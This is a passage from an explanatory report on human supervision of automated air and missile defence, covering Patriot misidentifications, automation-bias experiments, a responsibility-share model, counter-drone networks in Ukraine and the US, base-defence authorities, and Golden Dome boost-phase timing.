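After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby to get a second look at each target, but the order that ended the standby led to the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley points out that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. The standby setting let a person decide when the launchers were available, but it didn't give that person new evidence about the target or more skill in judging it.

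An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, saying he should have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and in his view the board judged them with hindsight.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule put a person firmly in charge, but a ballistic missile may arrive before a battery can ask for permission and receive an answer. Hawley says the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to engage, so the rule was never tested against one.

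He isn't against automation. He thinks operators who trust the system too little and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

This is one specialist's account, and he gives no error rates that would show how much better a well-trained crew performs. He also has a stake in the explanation, because he warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. But that was eleven years before the shootdowns, which makes his explanation harder to dismiss as hindsight. He says specialists can predict the kinds of errors that crews will make, but not how many or when.

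### Following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it in an experiment with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's and practised on five images with no time limit. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.

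After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. This average includes cases where the advice agreed with their first answer, so they probably changed their answers more often when it disagreed. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while greater knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

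A person who changes an answer may be sensibly taking correct advice rather than showing automation bias. People also changed their answers for a human analyst, and when the adviser was well tested, they did so more often than for the AI.

Trained military personnel would probably follow bad AI advice less often than the members of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, although Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to think the two groups would perform the task differently. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5, so they had good reason to want advice. A trained crew should do much better unaided. People with perfect practice scores changed 18 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every practice image wrong.

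Other differences could make crews more likely to follow advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an air defence operator often sees the software's label along with the track and may never form an independent opinion. The Army had also taught Patriot crews to trust the system. The experiment is good evidence that advice can change quick identifications, but its 23 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a trained crew would defer to its software.

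Asking crews how much they trust the software wouldn't reliably show how they will use it either. When USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, compared 17 military aviators' stated trust in automation with how they used it in a simulator, stated trust was not enough to predict their behaviour.

People can defer heavily to a machine even after a warning that it may be wrong. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university news release, describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong.

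Adding operators doesn't necessarily solve the problem if they all receive the same advice. Suppose three operators are each right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if the same false label misleads all three, the vote will be wrong.

### How much of the decision is the operator's

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much an operator contributes beyond the machine's advice. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible outcomes:

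H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

An outcome that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's advice and Z the action taken, which here is either to fire or not to fire:

Operator's share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the system will fire, for someone who doesn't know the advice, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The share is 0 if the operator always obeys, because the advice then determines the outcome, and 100 percent if the operator's choices are unrelated to the advice.

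Suppose the machine advises firing at half the tracks, and the operator follows its advice 98 percent of the time, whichever way it goes. The system then fires at half the tracks, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z | Y) = −(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits

The operator therefore accounts for about 14 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome.

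| How often the operator follows evenly split advice | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% |

The share also depends on how often the machine advises firing. If it advises firing at only one track in a hundred and the operator still goes against 2 percent of its advice, the share rises to about 74 percent. That is reasonable, because two-thirds of the shots would then be at tracks the machine advised against engaging.

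Douer and Meyer also calculate what share of the outcome a perfectly rational operator would determine. They describe the human and the machine by their sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. In their example, the operator's share falls below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's. The share is 40 to 60 percent if both are equally good, and 60 to 80 percent if both are equally poor. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may carry the blame for outcomes that the machine largely determined.

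The conclusion is sound, but a low share doesn't prove that an operator judged badly. Suppose the machine is wrong about two of 100 tracks. One operator checks every track, corrects both mistakes and accepts the other 98 recommendations. A second operator overrides two recommendations at random and accepts the rest. If the recommendations are split evenly between the two options, both operators have a share of about 14 percent, but the first makes no errors and the second makes almost four on average. An operator who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent.

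A better test of supervision would count how many of the machine's errors the operator corrects and how many of its correct recommendations the operator wrongly rejects. This requires knowing what each track actually was, which testers can control in a simulator but investigators may never establish after a battle.

The formula also measures influence over the action, not over its outcome. In the final trial of *Don't blame me*, every available action led to a crash, so a participant who chose freely could have a large share in the choice but no power to prevent the crash.

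Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time. It can therefore assign the same share to an operator who must approve each shot and to one who can only veto it. With unlimited time, the two operators might make the same decisions. But in the earlier thirty-track example, the operator could review only ten tracks, and the system's default determined what happened to the other twenty.

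### Training

Hawley wants crews to accept that the system can be wrong and to learn through experience when to trust it. He argues that crews need long, hands-on practice with difficult cases, and that designers should test new automation with skilled operators while there is still time to change it.

The Army adopted some of this after 2003. It added cases like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews how to question the system's labels, but didn't lengthen the courses much. Similar mistakes continued in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much the new training helped, but it evidently didn't solve the problem.

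Serious misidentifications are too rare in real operations for crews to get enough practice at catching them, so simulators have to include deliberate software errors. But if there are too many, crews may learn to hesitate over correct warnings as well.

General knowledge of AI may also help people decide which advice to accept. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done poorly in practice and then changed an answer. The share of these changes that were for the better rose with participants' background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways.

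### Displays and alarms

Morrison and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for better displays. Eight teams of expert naval officers each worked through two simulated missions with a new display and two without. The display replayed each track's height and range, listed planned responses and when to make them, and showed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment.

With the new display, the teams identified more of the important tracks early and midway through a mission, but not towards the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, but no more likely to take provocative steps such as warning aircraft or pointing fire-control radar at them.

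The officers most often used the parts of the display that gave a quick picture. They found the list of evidence useful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. Since the researchers tested the display as a whole, they couldn't tell which parts had improved performance. The sample was also small, with eight teams.

There is less evidence that displaying the software's confidence helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants chose uncrewed vehicles for a task with help from an automated adviser. Greater transparency helped them use its advice more accurately, but showing its confidence did not. Transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with a machine, so an explanation is most useful if it gives operators something they can check, such as the age of the last radar measurement.

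There seem to be few controlled experiments from 2025 or 2026 on people defending against drones. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) studies imperfect automated advice, but in a drone collision-avoidance task. The closest work on drone defence itself is *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. It draws design lessons from trials of several counter-drone systems, but doesn't report how large the improvements were.

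They write that operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect a drone, classify it, alert others and respond. To save time, they recommend that selecting a track automatically point a camera at it, and that the latest image, radio data and track history appear together. They also want the main map to show how uncertain and how old each track is. This might still help, even though displaying the software's confidence was found not to, because it is information about the target.

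Doroftei and colleagues suggest that testers measure the time from an alarm to its acknowledgement, from selecting a track to getting a camera on the target, and from the first alarm to a verified decision. If testers published those times along with the operators' error rates, designers could estimate much more accurately how many seconds to reserve for a human decision.

A system can also save time by raising fewer alarms. The simulated radar task in *Supporting dynamic change detection* had 33 changes in each four-minute exercise, but only eight were critical. If an alarm sounded for every change and each took five seconds to check, the operator would spend 165 of the 240 seconds on alarms. Checking only the critical ones would take 40 seconds. The difficulty is designing a filter that removes the other 25 without hiding a real threat.

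Doroftei and colleagues recommend ranking alarms by both severity and confidence, and combining repeated alarms about the same track. An operator learns little more from twenty alarms about one drone than from the first. Combining alarms about different tracks is riskier, because an operator who sees thirty tracks as a single alarm may not notice that one is a friendly aircraft.

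## Counter-drone networks

Cheap drones fly slowly, which gives defenders more time, but they can arrive in numbers that use up that time, as in the thirty-drone example. They are also small enough to escape detection until they are close. Counter-UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) networks therefore combine many inexpensive sensors with several kinds of effector.

### Detecting something small and slow

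A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. If a radar can detect an airliner at 200 kilometres, its range is 20 kilometres against a drone that reflects one ten-thousandth as much, and about 6 kilometres against one that reflects a millionth as much.

Slow flight also makes a drone hard to tell from its surroundings. Radars usually filter out slow objects to remove clutter such as trees, cars and birds, and the filter works on speed towards or away from the radar. If it discards anything slower than 20 metres a second, a drone flying at 30 metres a second straight towards the radar stays on the screen, but the same drone disappears if it flies at more than about 48 degrees to the radar's line of sight. Lowering the limit makes the drone visible again but also lets more birds through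 the filter. In The War Zone's *Here's What NORAD's Commander Just Told Us*, General Gregory Guillot, as head of the US–Canadian air defence command NORAD, described the smallest drones as flying within this clutter.

Other sensors can fill some of the gaps. The distances below are rough, and depend on the drone and the weather.

| Sensor | What it detects | Reach against a small drone | Main weakness |
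|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echoes | Several kilometres | Confuses drones with birds and ground clutter |
| Radio receiver | Control and video signals | Several kilometres | Misses drones that send no signals |
| Microphone | Engine and propeller noise | Hundreds of metres to a few kilometres | Wind, traffic and the slowness of sound |
| Camera | Visible light or heat | Hundreds of metres to a few kilometres | Cloud, and a narrow view when zoomed in |

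Sound takes 10 seconds to travel 3.4 kilometres, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves half a kilometre in that time. Microphones therefore work best in large networks, where one is usually close to the drone's path. A camera is better for checking what another sensor has found than for searching, because it can look closely at only one patch of sky at a time.

### Cost, time and bystanders

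No effector is best on every measure. The figures below are broad ranges and exclude the price of the launcher and other equipment.

| Effector | Reach | Cost per use | Time per engagement | Main risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Up to several kilometres | Almost nothing | Seconds, for many drones at once | Disrupts other radio and navigation signals |
| Gun | Up to a few kilometres | Tens to thousands of dollars | Seconds | Falling shells |
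| Laser | Up to a few kilometres in clear air | A few dollars of electricity | Several seconds for each drone | The beam continues past the target |
| Interceptor drone | Up to tens of kilometres | About $1,000 to $3,500 in Ukraine | Minutes | Wreckage from both drones |
| Guided missile | A few kilometres to more than 100 | About $100,000 to several million dollars | Seconds to minutes | Large debris |

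Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $1,000 to $2,000. If a $2,000 interceptor succeeds half the time, each interception costs $4,000 on average. That is far less than the price of a Lancet, a Russian attack drone that may cost up to $68,000. But it is more than twice the price of a basic Molniya, a simpler Russian drone that cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026).

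The gap between the cost of interceptors and the cost of drones was much wider in the Red Sea. The US Navy disclosed in January 2025 that it had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles in about 15 months of defending ships against Houthi drones and missiles. At roughly $2 million per SM-2 and $4 million per SM-6, the total was more than half a billion dollars. Some of the drones cost only thousands of dollars each, though the Navy also fired these interceptors at anti-ship missiles, which they were built to stop.

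Whether a single missile is worth firing at a drone depends on the damage it is likely to prevent, not on the drone's price. Suppose a $2 million missile has a 90 percent chance of stopping a $20,000 drone that would otherwise do $10 million of damage. Firing prevents $9 million of damage on average, so it is worth the money. The difference in price matters more in a large attack. A hundred such drones cost the attacker $2 million, while firing one missile at each costs the defenders $200 million, and they may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

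### Assigning a laser, a jammer and a drone

The assignment formula described earlier treats each weapon as a single shot that doesn't affect the others. Lasers and jammers don't fit that description.

A laser has to stay on one spot until it burns through. Suppose that takes 5 seconds, and turning to the next drone takes 1 second. Drones flying at 30 metres a second need 50 seconds to get from 2 kilometres away to 500 metres, so the laser has time to destroy eight. If thirty arrive together, other effectors have to stop the remaining 22. If the laser leaves a drone after 4 seconds to deal with a more urgent one, the first drone cools and flies on, and those 4 seconds are wasted. The software therefore has to plan the laser's time as well as choose its targets.

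A jammer can affect every drone in an area, including friendly ones. Suppose it would stop six of ten attackers, but the defenders can't tell in advance which six. They have four interceptor drones, each with a 70 percent chance of success. If they jam first and then send the interceptors after the four survivors, an average of 1.2 attackers get through. If they do both at once, some interceptors chase drones that the jammer would have stopped anyway, and an average of 2.9 get through. If the jammer also disables half of the interceptors, the average is 3.4.

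Jamming first takes time, so it may not be possible against fast drones. Defenders could instead jam only frequencies that their own drones don't use, or use interceptors that can finish the attack without a radio link. Attackers can also make their drones work without radio, in which case jamming has little effect.

### Ukraine's network

Ukraine has the largest counter-drone network in combat. US Air Force General James Hecker said in 2024 that it included nearly 10,000 microphones mounted on poles, costing $400 to $500 each. Software such as Virazh combines reports from different sensors into a single picture of the airspace, which gun crews can follow on tablets. The network's defences include fighter aircraft, missiles, jammers, mobile gun teams and interceptor drones.

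Ukraine's state defence-technology cluster, Brave1, began a competition for interceptor drones in April 2024. The interceptors had to catch targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour, according to Defence24. Russia launched about 2,800 Shahed attack drones in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026, or almost 200 a day.

Most of the automation is in the last part of the interceptor's flight. In a typical system, described in Delo.ua's *Дроны начинают сбивать "Шахеды" почти самостоятельно*, the pilot flies the interceptor to the area, finds and confirms the target, then lets the software home in. One model can take over at up to 2 kilometres from the target, and another manufacturer says its system locks on at up to 500 metres. A delay of tens of milliseconds can cause a miss, since two drones closing at 100 metres a second get 3 metres closer in 30 milliseconds. A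 sergeant in an interceptor unit told the outlet that getting to the right area and finding the target is harder than homing, and that bad weather still makes a large difference.

A newer interceptor from MaXon automates that earlier part too. According to Forsal's *Ukraińcy znaleźli sposób na roje Shahedów. Ta broń zmieni oblicze wojny*, it takes off at the press of a button, climbs and waits. An operator selects a target on a screen and starts the mission. The drone then flies there, finds the target and attacks it. One crew can run several at once, and each drone costs about $3,500.

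MaXon says the whole process ran automatically in 95 percent of cases. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, apparently describing the same system, said it automates 95 percent of the process, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны начали самостоятельно сбивать "Шахеды" (видео перехвата)*. These are different claims, and neither is a success rate. MaXon reported only a few confirmed Shahed kills in combat trials, so its figure must either be based on very few cases or include flights that didn't end in a kill.

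In both descriptions, a human is in the loop, because the operator picks the target and orders the attack. But the operator may make that decision minutes before the interceptor reaches the target, since flying 15 kilometres at 225 kilometres an hour takes four minutes. Operators corrected the route in some trials, so they could at least sometimes intervene after launch.

### How many drones Ukraine stops

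The Ukrainian military is intercepting a quickly rising share of jet-powered Shaheds. The figures below come from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026), UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The October number of jet drones is calculated from the published totals and percentages.

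| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per day | Jet drones stopped | Jet drones getting through per day | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 | Not given |
| October | About 127 | 66% | About 43 | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 | 91% |

The share of jet drones getting through fell from 45 to 23 percent, but Russia launched so many more that the number getting through fell only from 41 to 36 a day. On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate at 80 percent or more for jet drones and 95 to 100 percent for ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather.

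All these figures come from one side in the war, and the November figure for other drones includes decoys. The improvement against jet drones is not mainly due to cheap interceptors. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones, and that the fighters' air-to-air missiles are in short supply. Interceptor crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for their drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026).

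Jet Shaheds can reach 600 kilometres an hour, twice the MaXon interceptor's top speed. If sensors detect one 20 kilometres before it passes closest to the launch site, the interceptor has two minutes to get into its path and can fly only 10 kilometres in that time. If it misses, it can't catch up. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* that the jets have also cut mobile gun crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The new interceptor in the title, the Sting S, has destroyed its first jet drones.

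Ukraine reported shooting down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones near the front in the week from 29 October. That is 91 percent, but about 100 a day still got through. Libertad Digital notes that the figures don't show which effectors shot the drones down, so nobody can calculate the cost per kill from them.

### MADIS

The US Marine Corps' Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS) is a pair of armoured vehicles that carry sensors (a radar and cameras) and effectors (a jammer, a 30-millimetre gun and Stinger missiles). According to the Corps, one vehicle concentrates on detection and the other on attack, and they can work while moving. Janes reports that the Marines' Common Aviation Command and Control System handles the targeting data and controls the effectors.

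The gunner aims and fires from inside the vehicle using cameras and computers. The jammer can cut a drone's control link and video signal, according to Sandboxx's *The Marines' new air defense system is a game changer*. The crew can choose between the jammer and the gun near friendly drones or buildings, where one may be much safer than the other.

Marines began receiving MADIS in late 2024 (Ghiringhelli, 2026, *From MRAP to MADIS*), and a regiment based on Okinawa formally received it in June 2026. Anduril won a $200 million contract in March 2025 to give the system more autonomy and add a small interceptor drone. There seem to be no public figures for MADIS comparable with Ukraine's interception rates, so its performance against a large attack is unknown.

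### The case for acting first

Gainey, the US commander who wanted defences to choose their own effectors, justified this in August 2025 by predicting that drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences. He also said that Russia was making its drones more autonomous to evade American countermeasures, and that AI would help defences tell threats from other objects. Defense One, which reported the speech, cited Phalanx as evidence that automatic defence is not new.

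The arithmetic supports his argument when many drones arrive at once and almost everything in the sky is hostile. But he also made accurate identification a condition, and he wanted more sensors, intelligence and people as well as more autonomy. In two of the best-known American failures against drones, the main problems were identification and authority rather than reaction time.

### Seventeen nights at Langley

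Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to F-22 fighters, on 17 nights in December 2023. A retired general who saw them told CBS News in *Drone swarms inside the U.S. could be spying* that they ranged from small quadcopters to drones the size of a small car. NORAD's radars couldn't detect low-flying drones that people on the ground could see. The Air Force moved some of the F-22s to another base.

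Officials disagree about whether the base was allowed to fire. WHRO (2024), a local public broadcaster, reported that the commander had authority to shoot down drones judged to be a threat. But Rob Wittman, the local congressman, said that base officials had not received authority to respond, according to The War Zone's *OK To Shoot Down Cartel Drones Flying Over Border*. Both may be partly right, because US bases can always defend themselves against a hostile act or clear hostile intent, but the Air Force said that none of the drones appeared to show hostile intent.

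NORAD's role was limited to attacks of national consequence. Outside the base's perimeter, the Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FBI and local police all had some jurisdiction, but no agency was in charge.

A faster weapon would have made little difference, since officials had more than two weeks to decide what to do, and it could have made matters worse. A senior Biden administration official thought hobbyists were probably flying the drones, but Glen VanHerck, the head of NORAD at the time, disagreed. An automatic defence would have had to fire over a populated area without anyone knowing who was flying them.

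### Four minutes at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. According to the first official account, reported in The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, defenders mistook the drone for an American one returning to the base.

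The Army's later investigation, described by Stars and Stripes (2025), gives a different explanation. The hostile drone appeared on a screen at about 5:31 a.m., but the watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it landed. Team members recalled seeing two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. Nobody told the base to take cover, and the drone hit its living quarters about four minutes later.

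Four minutes was long enough to wake people and get many of them into bunkers. The base had received a warning of a possible attack about 90 minutes earlier. But its radars couldn't classify what they detected, and the crew was tired, poorly trained and unsure who could make decisions. The base had only jammers to counter drones. Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had refused requests for a system to shoot drones down and for a better radar.

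More automation could have helped here, by pointing a second camera at the unknown object or sounding an alarm. A false alarm would have disturbed people's sleep, but that is less serious than a mistaken shot, which could have destroyed the American drone. But if every bird had set off an alarm, the soldiers would soon have learned to ignore it. Most of the Army's changes concerned people. It shortened night shifts from 12 hours to 8, assigned more leaders and increased training.

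### Who may stop a drone over the United States

Langley exposed problems with the rules for defending bases against drones, which the Pentagon was still trying to fix two years later. A US law, section 130i, lets the military use counter-drone equipment to protect sites with any of nine types of mission, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (January 2026) found more than 20 documents governing this, some of them contradictory. Bases had to buy and test equipment before they could apply to use it, and a large percentage had no approval. Luke Air Force Base, which trains most of the world's F-35 pilots, did not qualify for protection.

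A policy signed on 8 December 2025 lets commanders defend an area beyond the base fence and treats unauthorised drone surveillance as a threat, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases* (2026). Under that policy, the drones at Langley could have counted as a threat without any sign of an attack. The commander would still have had to consider the risk to people below.

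The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 also lets trained state and local police officers stop drones, and an interim federal rule has governed this since 1 July 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), officers must judge from all the circumstances that there is a credible threat, and their response must be proportionate. Officers certified only to detect drones may not stop one, even in an emergency.

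Police normally give 30 days' notice of a counter-drone operation and submit a plan at least seven days before it, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). They must coordinate with the FAA beforehand and tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a system that can stop drones, or as soon as practical. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 9 kilometres in five minutes, so the engagement may be over before controllers hear about it, which makes the earlier coordination more important to nearby aircraft than the call.

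These rules suit planned events such as football matches better than surprise attacks, although prisons and critical infrastructure can get plans approved for up to a year. Few people are trained to use the new powers. The FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers by 1 July, while federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions at American World Cup venues by 20 June, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). The airport executives' association AAAE (2026) has asked for more training places and better information about operations near airports. The mobile-phone industry group CTIA is contesting the Federal Communications Commission's ruling on jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

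Two laser incidents in Texas in February 2026 showed why coordination matters. Border officers fired a laser borrowed from the military at what turned out to be party balloons, and the FAA, which had received no warning, closed the airspace over El Paso for several hours. Later that month, soldiers shot down one of the border agency's drones with a laser. The agency hadn't told them about the flight, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

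In March, officials tested a laser that automatically shuts down when it detects an aircraft's signals. It did so unexpectedly during the test because it had picked up an unrelated aircraft approaching Albuquerque. The FAA concluded that such lasers don't pose an undue risk to passenger aircraft, and signed a safety agreement with the Pentagon in April, but neither has released the text. By early September, a laser on the Texas border had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, with regular FAA coordination, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026).

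The automatic shut-off acts faster than an operator could, but it stops the laser rather than firing it. A mistaken shut-off may let a drone through. If the system depends on an aircraft's signals, it could also miss an aircraft whose transponder has failed, as investigators suspected the Tornado's had in 2003.

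## Golden Dome and interception from space

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned American system to defend against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country, as well as other attacks from the air. Some of its interceptors may orbit the Earth so that they can hit a long-range missile while its engines are still burning. The missile's flight may last 40 minutes, but the decision to fire such an interceptor would have to come about a minute after the missile's launch.

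### Two stages and one command system

General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, described its two stages in September 2026. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing equipment to defend against a "rogue nation" or a decapitation attack (a surprise strike on the country's leaders), according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The second, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. A Pentagon official said the target for a first working capability was summer 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

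Golden Dome's first stage may be modest. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could consist largely of the long-range interceptors already in Alaska, with Patriot and THAAD batteries and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear forces' headquarters.

Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the task force preparing Golden Dome for operations, described the aim of its command and control system as "any sensor, best shooter". This applies the principle behind the Integrated Battle Command System to a whole country. Choosing the best shooter makes the task harder, because the software has to compare all the interceptors that could reach a threat as well as connect them. The software also needs more accurate tracking data. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which supports the programme,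 acknowledges that today's American satellites can warn of a launch and predict where the missile will land, but can't track it accurately enough to guide an interceptor.

Nine companies are helping to develop the command and control system. Its first two large tests checked software and new links between sensors and effectors over longer distances than before, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place at White Sands in New Mexico in June 2026. In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the system had "passed with flying colors". The Pentagon has released few details, so outsiders can't tell how many targets the system tracked, how many false tracks it produced or how long its operators had to decide. Larger tests are due over the next year if Congress funds them.

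### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

The flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile has three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, its engines push it up to speed. It then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the warhead falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The interceptors in Alaska are designed to hit the warhead in the coasting phase, when it may be travelling among decoys. During the boost phase, the missile has usually not yet released decoys, and its exhaust is easy to detect.

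In those few minutes, satellites have to detect the exhaust, software has to estimate the missile's direction and work out where an interceptor could meet it, and the interceptor has to get there before the missile is fast enough to reach its target. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculated these timings for models of two North Korean missiles, one with liquid fuel and one with solid fuel, which burns faster.

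| | Liquid-fuelled missile | Solid-fuelled missile |
|---|---|---|
| Engines stop | 289 s after launch | About 170 s |
| Satellites detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Software can direct an interceptor | 65 s | 45 s |
| Last useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
| Time left for the interceptor's flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Orbiting interceptors needed for one missile | 400 | 1,600 |
| The same, with 30 s to decide | 500 | 3,600 |
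| Orbiting interceptors needed for ten missiles | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| The same, with 30 s to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

If the defence also has to protect Alaska, the last useful interception comes earlier, at 260 seconds for the liquid-fuelled missile and 145 seconds for the solid-fuelled one.

As with a cruise missile, the time for deciding is whatever remains after tracking and the interceptor's flight. If the interceptor needs the full 220 or 120 seconds, no time is left to decide, and the system has to fire as soon as it has worked out where to aim, 15 to 20 seconds after detection.

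The American Physical Society uses "decision time" to mean extra time for checking whether the launch is real, whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile, and whether the defence is working. Without that time, software would have to make all three checks while still calculating the missile's path. The Society says that better sensors and machine learning might speed this up, but nobody has quantified by how much.

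An earlier study by the same society, described in Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost Phase Missile Defense*, found that so little time would remain after firing that the defence "could fire only once" during the boost phase. If that attempt failed, other interceptors would have to try during the coasting phase.

Interceptors on ships or drones would be cheaper to keep in place than interceptors in orbit, but off the coast of North Korea they would have to chase the missile as it flew inland over China. The 2025 study found no safe position from which they could protect the northeastern United States against the solid-fuelled missile, even if they fired automatically. Avoiding this problem is the main attraction of putting interceptors in orbit.

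### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

A satellite in low orbit can't stay over one country. At a height of 500 kilometres, it circles the Earth about every 95 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it. Interceptors on the wrong side of the Earth can't arrive in time, as Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, pointed out in 2003, and neither can most of those on the right side.

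Suppose, using invented numbers, that an interceptor averages 4 kilometres a second and has 200 seconds to reach a missile. It can reach a missile up to 800 kilometres from where its satellite will be by then. A circle of that radius covers about a 300th of the sphere on which the satellites move. If 300 satellites were spread evenly, an average of one would be in reach, but sometimes there would be none, so a reliable defence needs more. If the missile burns faster and leaves only 100 seconds, the radius halves to 400 kilometres. Each interceptor then covers a quarter of the area, and the defence needs four times as many. The American Physical Society's estimates of the number of interceptors needed against one missile also differ by a factor of four, from 400 to 1,600.

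Stopping ten missiles launched at once would require ten interceptors within reach at the same moment, which takes about ten times as many satellites as stopping one. Missiles launched five minutes apart would meet different interceptors, because the satellites' motion brings new ones into range in about 200 seconds. That motion also continually changes which interceptor should go to which missile.

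The Congressional Budget Office estimated that defending against ten missiles would take 7,800 space-based interceptors, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). That is between the American Physical Society's figures for liquid-fuelled and solid-fuelled missiles. The interceptors would cost $720 billion over two decades, out of $1.2 trillion for a shield that did everything the president ordered. Guetlein, whose own estimate for Golden Dome is $185 billion, says the office did not estimate the cost of the system he is building.

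DefenseScoop reports that he has also told Congress he won't produce space-based boost-phase interceptors if they are unaffordable or can't be built in sufficient numbers. Twelve companies have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027.

### The price of 30 seconds

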